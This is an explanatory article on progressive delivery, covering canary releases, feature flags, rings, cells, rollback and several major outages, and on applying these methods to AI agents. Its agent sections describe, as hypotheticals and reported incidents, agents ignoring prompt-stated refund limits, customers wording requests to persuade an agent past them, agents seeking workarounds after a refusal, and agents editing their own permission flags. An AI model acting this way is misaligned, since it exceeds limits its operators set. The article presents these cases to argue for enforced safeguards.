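# Progressive delivery, canary releases and automatic rollback, from software to AI agents

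## What is progressive delivery?

Progressive delivery is the practice of releasing a new version of software to a few users or machines first, measuring what happens, and then widening or withdrawing the release. The term covers several older techniques. *Deployment strategies*, a unit of Microsoft's online training, lists canary releases, rings and feature flags under it, and describes their common idea as expanding the audience in controlled steps as long as the measurements stay healthy.

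### The trouble with testing

Software teams test a new version before they install it, but faults still get through. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's reliability engineering workbook, gives two reasons. A test environment is never identical to production, the machines and data that serve real users, and the tests probably don't cover every situation that can arise there. Google Calendar had an outage after plenty of testing, none of which followed the path that real use took.

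Software also tends to break when a new version is released. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* classifies outages between 2010 and 2017 by trigger, using a sample of thousands of internal incident reports. New program code triggered 37% of them, configuration changes 31%, and hardware 2%. These figures come from one company and cover only triggers. A push of new code may only expose a weakness that had been in the system for years. The figures also don't show how many pushes caused no harm. Still, if about two thirds of outages begin with a change that somebody chose to make, the way people make changes is an obvious place to look for improvement.

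Operators who use progressive delivery accept that some new versions will be bad and try to limit the harm each one does. IT departments traditionally changed as little as possible, putting off updates and pushing back on users' requests, as del Amo Casado describes in *Advancing safe deployment practices*. But security patches and bug fixes are changes too, so avoiding change leaves old faults in place.

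### Deployment and release

Deployment means installing a new version on production machines, whether or not any user sees it. Release means letting users or traffic reach that version. *Decoupling deployment from release* (2015), a note from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends keeping the two terms strictly distinct. Separating the two steps lets engineers deploy often, in small and less risky increments, while the business side decides when customers see a feature.

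In *Patterns*, Jez Humble, co-author of the standard book on the subject, describes a 2005 project where installing the software took tens of minutes, but switching to the new version or back again caused less than a second of downtime. The gap between installation and release can also be much longer. Adam Zimman, who worked at the code-hosting company GitHub in 2014 and 2015, recalls in Heavybit's podcast episode *The Story Behind Progressive Delivery* that entire products ran on the live site but only GitHub staff could see them. GitHub hid them with feature flags, settings that a program reads while it runs to decide whether a given user gets a given behaviour.

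Engineers' everyday speech is looser than this. "Canary deployment" and "canary release", for instance, usually mean the same thing.

### Canaries and their relatives

A canary is the small part of production that receives a new version for a limited time so that engineers can check whether the change breaks anything. The rest of production stays on the old version and serves as the control. Both handle real traffic at the same time, so if the canary does worse by more than chance would explain, the new version is the most likely cause.

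An A/B test uses much the same mechanism to find out which of two designs people respond to better, and Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". The purposes differ, though, and *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises against using one trial for both, because an A/B test can need days to gather enough data, whereas a team wants its canary finished in minutes or hours.

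In blue-green deployment, a team keeps two production environments, as alike as possible, with only one live. It installs the new version on the idle one, checks it, and then redirects all traffic there. If the new version fails, the team can quickly point the traffic back. Fowler's *Blue Green Deployment* (2010) mentions that the team must then deal with transactions that went through the new version while it was live. Google's engineers add that the arrangement takes twice the machines and has no control group, because all traffic moves at once. The team has to compare behaviour after the switch with behaviour before it, which may mean comparing a Monday with a weekend.

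A ring is one of an ordered series of user or machine groups that receive a release in turn. The order determines who is exposed to a fault first. For its online services, Microsoft releases a new version to the team that built it, then to all Microsoft employees, and then to an initial portion of outside customers.

Rollback means returning the running system to an earlier version or configuration. During a canary release, it can be as simple as sending the affected users back to the old version, which is still running.

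### What a canary saves

Google works through an example with a simple web service. A defective new version fails 20% of the requests that reach it. If the team releases it to everyone, 20% of all requests fail. If the team sends it 5% of the traffic and the old version handles the rest without trouble, the overall error rate is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the operator's target, which engineers call a service level objective, or SLO. It is usually stated as the share of requests that should succeed. The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with an SLO of 99.9% that receives 3 million requests over four weeks. Its error budget is 0.1% of those requests, or 3,000 errors, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

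The two examples together show how much a canary limits the damage from a bad release. Three million requests spread evenly over four weeks come to roughly 4,460 an hour. If the defective version is released to everyone, it fails about 890 requests an hour and uses up the four-week budget in under three and a half hours. If it is released to 5% of traffic, it fails about 45 an hour, and the budget would last nearly three days. If the team spots the fault and rolls back after one hour, the full release will have used 30% of the budget and the canary 1.5%.

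This calculation assumes, as Google's does, that detection and rollback take about the same time in both cases. But detection can take longer with a small canary, because the fault is harder to see. On a chart of the whole service, an error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise. The fault becomes clear only when engineers chart the two versions separately and see that one fails a fifth of its requests while the other fails almost none.

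Google's teams also use the error budget to decide whether they may release at all. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers can push new versions while some of the quarter's budget remains. Once outages have used it up, releases stop for a time and the effort goes into testing and resilience. This rule addresses a long-running conflict between developers, who tend to be judged by how fast they ship, and reliability engineers, who tend to be judged by how rarely the service fails. Before there was a budget, the outcome could depend on who negotiated better. The rule also helps explain why the reliability target is below 100%, since a target of 100% would leave no budget for releasing new versions.

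An error budget counts failures without weighing their severity, a weakness that Google's engineers acknowledge. *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a contact management application in which one fault stops profile pictures from loading and another shows users someone else's private contacts. The two faults could produce the same number of errors, but the engineers consider it appropriate to take the entire service down for the second. A footnote to the 5% example similarly notes that the arithmetic covers availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak.

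### From coal mines to a brand name

The canary in "canary release" comes from the work of the physiologist John Scott Haldane. In 1896 an explosion at the Tylorstown colliery in Wales killed 57 men and boys. Haldane examined this and other mining disasters for the British government and, according to The Physiological Society's *The Haldane apparatus*, concluded that most of the miners had survived the blast and that carbon monoxide had poisoned them afterwards. He proposed taking small animals underground as a warning. Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine* explains that canaries suited the job because their fast, efficient breathing made them collapse well before the gas became critical for people. Britain outlawed the practice in 1986.

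The canary metaphor is slightly off. Canaries in mines gave warning because they were more sensitive to gas than the miners were, but users in a software canary are usually no more sensitive to a fault than anyone else. The method works because there are few of these users and engineers are watching.

Most of the engineering developed within continuous delivery, the discipline that Humble and David Farley described in their book of that name. *Continuous Delivery* (2013), an article on Fowler's site, defines it as building software so that a team could release it at any time. People often confuse it with continuous deployment, in which every change that passes the tests goes into production automatically. The article already describes a gradual release, in which a retailer gave its new online system to employees, then to invited premium customers, and then to everybody. Humble's *Four Principles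 of Low-Risk Software Releases* (2012) also recommends incremental releases, along with separating deployment from release and working in small batches. The argument for small batches is that if a deployment of tens of lines of code fails, engineers have only those lines to search.

The parts existed for years before anybody presented them together under one name. James Governor (2018), a co-founder of the industry analyst firm RedMonk, proposed the name on 6 August 2018 in *Towards Progressive Delivery*, for what the post called a new basket of skills and technologies. A couple of months earlier, Sam Guckenheimer of Microsoft had told Governor how the company released changes to one group of its own staff first and then gradually widened the "blast radius", the set of users, data or systems that one fault can harm. Guckenheimer called this "progressive experimentation". Governor tried out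 "progressive delivery" on Zimman, who by then worked at LaunchDarkly, a company that sells feature flags. Zimman recalls in the Heavybit episode that "experimentation" was unsuitable because it immediately made people think of statistical significance. Banks and other regulated firms also disliked the sound of "continuous delivery".

In one of the post's examples, a team at IBM could have updated 1,500 installations around the world within a minute. It chose to go region by region, starting with Sydney, because versions that had worked in two trial environments still broke in production.

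The label had commercial uses from the start. LaunchDarkly had a product to sell under it, and Governor disclosed in his post that IBM and Microsoft were RedMonk clients. But he did not claim to have invented the practice. "I just gave it a name," he wrote on the RedMonk site in early 2020.

### Releasing an AI agent

In the same episode, Governor says progressive delivery has become highly relevant to AI companies because it lets them roll out models safely and roll them back. Zimman cites OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, which makes tools for managing features, as a sign that AI cannot do without progressive delivery. The purchase is decent evidence that OpenAI wanted such tools, but it doesn't show how well the methods suit AI agents.

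An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. It might look up an order, write an email and issue a refund without anyone specifying those steps in advance. Singapore's government published guidance on such systems in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the guidance as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. A summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, contrasts agents with earlier AI by their ability to take actions, adapt to new information and deal with other agents and systems on people's behalf.

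Code and configuration mostly determine how a version of ordinary software behaves. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt (its standing written instructions), the tools it can call, its memory of earlier work, and the rules that constrain it. An agent version is the combination of all these parts, and changing any of them creates a new version. Microsoft uses a similar definition in Foundry, its platform for building agents, where each version is a fixed snapshot and editing a single prompt creates a new one. The agent's web address stays the same, and its operator chooses which version runs there, so deploying a version is separate from releasing it.

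Two of the parts, tools and memory, are harder to keep fixed. On the same platform, several agents can share a set of tools, and Microsoft describes how teams can update that set separately from the agents, so an agent may gain a tool even though its own snapshot has not changed. Microsoft (2026) also lists procedural, user and session memory among Foundry's features, and an agent that accumulates such memories may act differently in its fourth week than in its first, even if nobody has edited it.

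The larger difference is that operators can gradually expand an agent's permissions as well as its reach. Reach is how many users, tasks or systems the new version works with, and it is mostly what a company varies when it releases ordinary software gradually. Permissions are the actions the agent is technically able to take and the limits on them. An operator can expand either one without changing the other.

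Take a hypothetical shop whose agent handles 10,000 complaints a day, and suppose a new version misjudges 1% of the complaints it sees. At 5% reach it gets 500 complaints and misjudges 5. At full reach it misjudges 100. The worst these mistakes can cost in a day, at one refund per complaint, depends on both dimensions:

| Permissions | 5% reach | Full reach |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply for a person to check | 5 poor drafts | 100 poor drafts |
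| Issues refunds of up to £50 | £250 | £5,000 |
| Issues refunds of up to £2,000 | £10,000 | £200,000 |

A 5% canary with the high refund limit can lose twice as much money as a full release with the low one. Refund losses grow in proportion to the number of mistakes. But if the agent is also allowed to delete records from a database that all customers share, one mistake in the canary can harm every customer, so keeping the canary at 5% no longer limits the blast radius.

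Ordinary software can do this sort of damage too. Google warns against generating artificial traffic for a billing system, because the system might start charging real customers. But in that case a programmer wrote the charging step and decided when it runs. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so permission to use a tool covers every use the limits allow, including uses nobody thought of. Under the Singapore framework, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, organisations should consider whether an agent's actions are reversible and how much sensitive data it can access, and give it only the tools and data the task requires.

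## How do feature flags work, and can they limit what an AI agent does?

An introductory book from O'Reilly explains feature flags using the example of an online shop with a new product carousel. The program checks whether the flag "product-carousel" is on for the current user, then shows either the carousel or the classic page. The code for both is already on the server.

### One evaluation, step by step

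Suppose the shop wants to show the carousel to 5% of its customers. Software from Statsig, the flag company that OpenAI bought, calculates whether a customer is in that 5% each time it checks, using a method that always gives the same result for the same customer. Statsig engineer VanHaren (2024) points out in *Building an experimentation platform* that looking customers up in a table instead would require a slow database query for every check.

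Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* describes how a server checks a feature flag. The server holds all the rules in memory, so a check takes under a millisecond. The program supplies what it knows about the user, such as an ID, a country and a subscription plan, and goes through the rules in order until one matches. Overrides come first and name particular users who always or never get the feature, such as the developers building it. Targeting rules come next, with conditions like "customers on the enterprise plan".

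A rule may also have a percentage, and for that the software uses a hash function, which turns any text into a large, random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same text. Statsig joins the user's ID to a salt, a piece of text unique to that rule (a simpler system could use the flag's name), and keeps the remainder after dividing the hash by 10,000:

bucket = SHA256(salt + user ID) mod 10,000

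Every user therefore has a bucket between 0 and 9,999. A 5% rollout covers the buckets below 500, so a customer in bucket 312 sees the carousel and a customer in bucket 7,140 does not. If the shop raises the rollout to 25%, the threshold moves to 2,500. The first customer keeps the carousel, as does everyone else who already had it, and the second gets it only once the rollout passes 71.4%.

The same users also get the feature first each time a team restarts a rollout, unless the team has created a new rule with a new salt. For example, if a team raises a flag to 50%, drops it to 0% because of a bug and then returns it to 50%, the same half of the users get the feature again.

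Each flag needs its own salt. Otherwise, Amplitude's *Experiment Evaluation* notes, the users who get the new version in one experiment would get it in all of them. If 20 flags were each set to 5% and shared a hash, the same 5% of customers would get all 20 unfinished features and everyone else would get none. With independent hashes, about 64% of customers would get at least one, but fewer than one in 300 would get five or more.

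The choice of ID matters too. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets operators hash a user, an account, an organisation or a single request, according to *Percentage rollouts* in its documentation. With request IDs, a customer might see the carousel on one page and lose it on the next. A missing ID causes a less obvious problem. Statsig's software puts all requests with an empty ID in the same bucket, so a "5%" rollout includes either all of them or none.

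Facebook built a similar system, Gatekeeper, which Colyer (2015) describes in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, a summary of a paper by the company's engineers. Gatekeeper first checks a set of conditions, called restraints, such as whether the user is an employee or which phone they have. If the user meets them, it applies the rollout percentage. A typical launch starts with the feature's developers, moves through 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, then 5% of users in one region, and then goes worldwide in steps. Gatekeeper ran billions of checks per second and used a significant share of the processing power of Facebook's front-end servers. The engineers thought this was worthwhile because Gatekeeper let them try out new features quickly.

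### Switching a feature off

A kill switch is a flag that stays in the program so that someone can turn a feature off in an emergency. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* explains that engineers who find a problem can switch off the Gatekeeper flag instead of going back to an earlier version of the site. Switching off a flag is also more precise than a rollback. Dave Karow of the flag vendor Split Software, quoted in a post on RedMonk's site, gives the example of a deployment with five changes, one of them faulty. Rolling back the deployment withdraws all five, but with flags the team can turn off the faulty one and leave the other four live.

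Facebook's engineers wrote that they could disable a feature "instantaneously", but the timings Colyer reports are a bit slower. A configuration change spent about ten minutes in its own canary, then took about 5 seconds to enter the shared repository, another 5 to reach the distribution system, and about 4.5 to reach hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents. An emergency switch-off would therefore take around 15 seconds without the canary and over ten minutes with it. Servers also receive the change at different moments, so for a few seconds the feature is on for some and off for others.

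Phones can take much longer to pick up a changed flag. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes how Uber's mobile apps fetch their flag values when they start. An app left open may keep a value that Uber has since changed.

The flag service can also fail, so the program needs another source for its answer. OpenFeature, an open standard for flag software, requires programmers to supply a default value with every check. Under its *Flag Evaluation API*, the check must return that default after a network failure or any other error, and must never crash the program. Facebook's servers could instead read an old copy of the configuration from their own disks, even if every part of the distribution system was down.

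An old copy of a flag's value is fine for a product carousel but can be dangerous for a kill switch, because a server that has lost contact with the flag service may keep using "on" long after an engineer has chosen "off". The program gets no error and never uses the default, because it still has a stored value to read. An operator who needs the switch to work in an outage has to give the stored copy an expiry time and make "off" the default. The feature will then stop whenever the flag service is down for longer than the expiry time.

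Flipping a flag is a change to production, and a bad configuration sent everywhere at once can take down a whole service. Facebook treated configuration much like code. Software checked that the values were valid, a colleague reviewed the change, automated tests ran in a sandbox if the change affected the main site, and a canary tool then released it in stages.

### Old flags and old code

Once a feature has reached everyone, or the team has abandoned it, its flag is no longer needed. Developers should then delete the flag and the code for the unused option, but they often don't. InfoQ (2020) reported that Uber's engineers were managing more than 6,000 flags. The person who created a flag might have changed teams or left the company, and developers had little incentive to remove old flags. It could also be hard to tell whether a flag was obsolete, because developers might have kept it as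 a kill switch for a fully released feature.

Uber wrote a tool called Piranha to delete old flags. Each week an automated process listed the flags that nobody had modified for some time, such as eight weeks, and Piranha prepared a code change removing each flag and the code that depended on it. It sent the change to the flag's author, who could accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still in use. By March 2020 Uber had removed about 2,000 flags this way. Barik and colleagues write that old flags left in place can slow builds, confuse developers and make the program less reliable, because an error in the flag service could make it run code that everyone thought was dead.

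Flags also multiply the number of versions of the software. Ten independent on/off flags allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. No team tests them all. Girish Patangay, an engineering manager at Facebook, told a 2018 meetup that everyone in the room had a slightly different version of the site, mainly because of Gatekeeper (Harrison, 2018, *The Billion Versions of Facebook You've Never Seen*). Most of these combinations are probably harmless because most flags are unrelated, but two features that each passed their own trial can still fail together.

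The best-known accident with an old flag happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders to send to the market. The program contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counting step elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

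In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages gave little protection because the flag's new use did not begin until the programme opened.

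That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. Over 45 minutes, it sent out millions of smaller orders for 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million. While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That made things worse, because the flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

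Reusing a flag was only one of several failures. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the company had not designed them as alerts. Knight also had no procedure for halting the order program when it malfunctioned. Two simple habits, deleting dead code and never giving an old flag a new meaning, would still have prevented the accident.

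### Limits that the model cannot ignore

An operator could try to limit an agent with an instruction in its prompt, such as "never refund more than £50". The model produces its next action from this instruction and everything else in its input, including whatever the customer has written. It will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. After Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

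A comment and a scandal don't show how often models break such rules, and the rate will vary by model. But the argument for firmer limits holds even if the rate is low. If the hypothetical shop's agent handles 10,000 complaints a day and ignores its refund limit in one case out of a thousand, it breaks the limit ten times a day. A customer who finds wording that reliably persuades the agent can make that number much higher.

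The alternative is to check the limit in ordinary software outside the model. A tool gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, can inspect each call before passing it on. The operator can also restrict the credential, the digital key that the agent's software presents to other systems. If the key gives access only to order records, the payment system will reject a refund whatever the model writes. The operator can block network connections too, as in a Cloudflare code sample that lets programs written by an agent reach a single chat room and nothing else on the internet. Cloudflare's *Building the agentic cloud* (2026) also describes permissions restricted to particular resources and automatic revocation of credentials. These vendor announcements are evidence that such controls are on sale, but not that they work well in practice.

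Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software stopped new orders when the account went over, so the limit was something like one written in an agent's prompt. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limit. Knight also had checks before orders reached the faulty program, but it lacked an adequate check at the last point before the market. For an agent, that point is the tool call.

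Whether a flag can limit an agent therefore depends on which program reads it. A flag that only swaps one prompt for another changes what the model is asked to do, but doesn't enforce it. If the gateway reads the flag and refuses the call, the limit holds as long as the agent has no other route to the tool and cannot edit the flag. The second condition needs attention now that agents operate flags themselves. sysdesign-wiki's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's plan for coding agents that write a feature behind a flag, release it to a small group, watch the measurements, and then expand it or turn it off, within boundaries that a human sets. That seems reasonable for a website feature such as a carousel, but an agent that can edit the flags for its own permissions has no enforced limit.

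### A refund tool with three flags

Suppose the shop puts its refund tool behind a gateway that reads three flags. The first makes the tool available or unavailable. The second is a number, the largest refund allowed, currently £50 (flags can hold numbers as well as on/off values). The third selects customers: 5% of them, by customer ID. If a check fails with an error, the defaults are "unavailable", £0 and "not selected". The gateway checks all three each time the agent calls the tool:

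| The agent asks for | Tool available? | Within £50? | Customer selected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 for the customer in bucket 312 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| £80 for the same customer | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| £30 for the customer in bucket 7,140 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| £30 for the customer in bucket 312, after the shop turns the tool off | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The shop can now expand reach by raising the percentage, and permissions by raising the amount. It should select customers by customer ID rather than by request, because otherwise an agent that retries after a refusal would get a new 5% chance each time. The gateway should take the ID from the shop's order records, since an agent that can supply any ID can choose one that passes. The gateway should also refuse calls with no ID, which might otherwise land in a bucket below 500.

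The three flags leave a large gap, because an agent that may not refund £80 can still refund £40 twice. In the earlier example, the agent misjudged 5 of the 500 complaints it received each day at 5% reach, and at £50 each those mistakes could cost the shop at most £250 a day. That limit holds only if each complaint leads to no more than one refund, which none of the flags guarantees. Each flag check is independent of earlier ones, so the gateway has to keep its own running total of refunds for each order and each day. It also has to reserve the money before paying it out, or two simultaneous calls could both pass. Power Peg went wrong because it lacked this kind of count.

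By keeping a running total, the gateway can limit how much money is lost to bad refund decisions, but it can't check whether a particular £30 refund is deserved.

### Turning the flag off in the middle of a task

An agent may need many steps to finish a job, so an operator will often turn a flag off while tasks are under way. Say a customer complains about two broken lamps that were £30 each, and the gateway allows refunds of up to £60 per order. The agent refunds the first lamp and emails the customer that the second refund is coming. The shop then turns the refund tool off. When the agent requests the second refund, the gateway rejects it, so the customer has only £30 and the agent can't send the rest as promised.

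The switch does not reverse the first £30 payment or recall the email already sent. A call that passed the check just before the switch-off may still go through at the payment company. With Facebook's 15-second delay, and 10,000 complaints spread evenly over the day, one or two more complaints would typically arrive before every server had the new setting. If the change had to go through a ten-minute canary first, about 70 would arrive.

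If the gateway had checked the flags only at the start of the task, the agent could have kept paying until it finished, which is why the gateway checks them at every call. But it usually makes more sense to choose the versions of the model and prompt once and keep them for the whole task, since new instructions halfway through may not fit the work already done.

If the refusal is only an unexplained error, the agent may treat it as a temporary fault and keep trying, or look for another way to satisfy the customer, such as a voucher. A clearer refusal would state that refunds are off and direct the agent to pass the case to a member of staff, with a list of what it has already done. The agent might ignore this instruction, so the same switch should cover every tool that can give away money.

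### Prompts need review too

A limit in a prompt may be unreliable, but the prompt still has a large effect on what an agent does, and an operator can change it in seconds. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody at xAI changed the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

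xAI did not name the person or explain how they got past the review. It had also blamed an unapproved change for an episode in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had a review rule, but staff could evidently put a prompt into production without following it. A refund limit that exists only in the prompt has the same weakness. The system that installs prompts should reject any version without a recorded approval. It should also release new prompts in stages, as Facebook did with configuration. xAI's list of remedies did not include staged release, although a canary might well have exposed a chatbot that kept changing the subject to South Africa.

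Publishing prompts helps only if the published copy matches the one in use. After the antisemitic posts that July, KEYT reported, xAI blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours and quoted the instructions at fault. The programmer Simon Willison found that one of those sentences wasn't in the history of xAI's published prompts. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

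## How do rings, regions and cells contain a bad release?

With rings, the operator releases to one group at a time, waits after each, and goes on to the next only if nothing has gone wrong. With regions and cells, the operator runs several separate copies of the service, so a fault in one copy doesn't affect customers of the others. Rings help only if a person or program notices the fault before the next step, but separate copies can contain a fault even if nobody has noticed it.

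### Rings and waiting times

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, releases changes in seven steps: stage, canary, pilot, light region, heavier region, half of the region pairs, and then the other half (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Gandalf*). A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world.

The stage step is a test environment. The canary step is two complete Azure regions that host some of Microsoft's own services and a few outside customers who have agreed to receive changes early. Del Amo Casado says engineers also cause failures there on purpose to practise recovering from them. The pilot step is still small but has more varied hardware, because some faults appear only on certain processors or storage systems. Azure pairs each region with another that can hold a second copy of customers' data. The last two steps update one region of each pair before the other, so a bad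 change shouldn't hit both copies at once.

A rollout pauses between steps for a bake time, during which problems may appear. Microsoft sets the minimum centrally, so developers can't shorten it just because they feel confident in their change. The wait has to cover different kinds of use. Office workers log on in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a three-hour wait would miss one group or the other. According to Li and colleagues, most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of a rollout, but one took more than 32 hours to surface because only particular uses triggered it.

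Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its regions into waves. AWS engineer Clare Liguori described the system in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) later sent to the US standards agency NIST. AWS then had 24 regions, divided into 76 availability zones, which are separate sites within a region. Updating one zone at a time would have been safest, but a change could have taken weeks to reach everyone. In Liguori's example, the first wave is one quiet region. The second is one busy region, where customers are likely to use all the new code. Three regions follow, then up to twelve, then the rest.

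Within each wave, the new version starts on "one box", a single machine or its equivalent, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. The automated release pipeline then replaces up to a third of the machines at a time. Some teams deploy to 5% of machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time.

The pipeline waits at least one hour after each one-box step, 12 hours after the first wave and two to four hours after each later one. Those minimum waits add up to 22 to 28 hours before the last wave begins, so a fault like Azure's 32-hour one could reach the last wave. A typical release takes four or five business days, however, because the pipeline also pauses between zones and starts no deployments at night or at weekends, when engineers are slower to respond.

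Waiting a set number of hours may not be enough to reveal a fault, because a quiet service may receive hardly any requests in an hour. AWS teams therefore also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular operation, before the release continues.

Urgent fixes leave less time for a staged rollout. AWS shortens the waits but keeps every step, and asks some of its most senior engineers to examine the change. Microsoft can send a fix to all of Azure at once if a vulnerability is critical enough, although del Amo Casado describes such exceptions as very rare. The AWS rule looks safer, because even a few minutes on one machine would expose a version that crashes as soon as it starts.

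### Cells and shuffle sharding

A failure in one region can disrupt several services at once. On 20 August 2026, an outage of 2 hours and 22 minutes centred on Google's Oregon region disrupted storage, computing and access control (Google Cloud, 2026). To limit the damage from a failure, operators can divide a service further into cells, isolated copies that each handle a fixed share of the customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to a ship's bulkheads, which confine flooding to one compartment.

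Cells share no data with each other. If a service has ten cells and one fails, 90% of requests go through as usual, according to AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures*. It also warns against letting cells grow without limit. If one cell grows to hold half the customers, a bad release there can affect that entire half. All the cells share the router that sends each customer to the right cell, so a bad release of the router can still affect everybody.

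Cells also help when a single customer triggers the fault. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a service with eight workers, the machines that handle requests. One customer sends a request that crashes any worker that receives it. If every worker serves every customer, the request passes from one worker to the next until all eight are down. If the operator splits the workers into four fixed pairs, the request crashes only that customer's pair, which serves a quarter of all customers.

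Shuffle sharding is a way of doing better with the same eight machines. Each customer gets two workers, but the operator picks them from all the possible pairs:

(8 × 7) / 2 = 28

If the operator assigns pairs at random, another customer's overlap with the troublesome one looks like this:

| Workers in common | Number of pairs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% |
| One | 12 | 42.9% |
| Neither | 15 | 53.6% |

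Out of 1,000 other customers, about 250 would lose service with fixed pairs and about 36 with shuffled pairs. With shuffled pairs, roughly 430 more would lose one of their two workers, and their software would have to retry with the other. Customers whose software gives up after one failure benefit much less from shuffling.

AWS invented the method for Route 53, its service for looking up the internet addresses behind domain names. Attackers often flood the service with traffic. Route 53 assigns each domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and AWS ensures that no two domains share more than two servers.

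Cells and shards contain a bad release only if it reaches them a few at a time. If the operator installs a bad version on all eight workers at once, the arithmetic above doesn't help, because every customer loses both of their workers.

### Five large outages

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. It already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out frequent configuration files for spotting new attack techniques, but it promised to stagger their rollout only after one of them crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

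CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition behind the file, which listed 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21, so the program had never needed the missing value. The new file required a specific value in that field, and the program read past the end of its list when it tried to check it. Testers had also used the wildcard, and four earlier files of this type had worked well in production.

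CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed still needed repair. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. The computers crashed when the operating system next sent a certain kind of routine message, so a canary release to a few machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike has since added rings and bake time for these files, and customers can choose where and when to install them.

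Google released the code behind its outage of 12 June 2025 in stages. Its incident report, reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, a Google customer, describes a new check on customers' quotas that went out region by region after 29 May. The rollout never tested the faulty part of the check, which ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, because there were no such policies yet. Two weeks later, somebody added one with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the program that approves requests to Google Cloud crashed in all of them.

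Engineers had a switch to turn off the new check and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes. But although Google had staged the release, it had not staggered the restarts, and in some larger regions so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google promised to copy such data gradually, even where the business wants it everywhere at once, and to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

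Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was similar. The company reported that a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The program that reads the file crashed because the file now exceeded its fixed limit on the number of entries. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but it rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent each copy to its whole network. For a while good and bad files alternated, depending on which part of the database had produced them, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare later said it would check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input and add more network-wide off switches.

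Azure Front Door, Microsoft's global network for delivering websites, failed on 29 October 2025 after what Microsoft called an inadvertent configuration change. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the change stopped machines across the world from loading properly, and InfoQ (2025) put the disruption at nearly nine hours. Microsoft had checks that should have stopped the change, but a software defect let it bypass them, according to *Azure outage* (2025), a blog post from the next day.

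Microsoft blocked further configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. It also set a goal of returning to the last working configuration within about ten minutes. According to Advania's *Azure Front Door*, one of the new safeguards, named Food Taster, checks every change before it reaches production.

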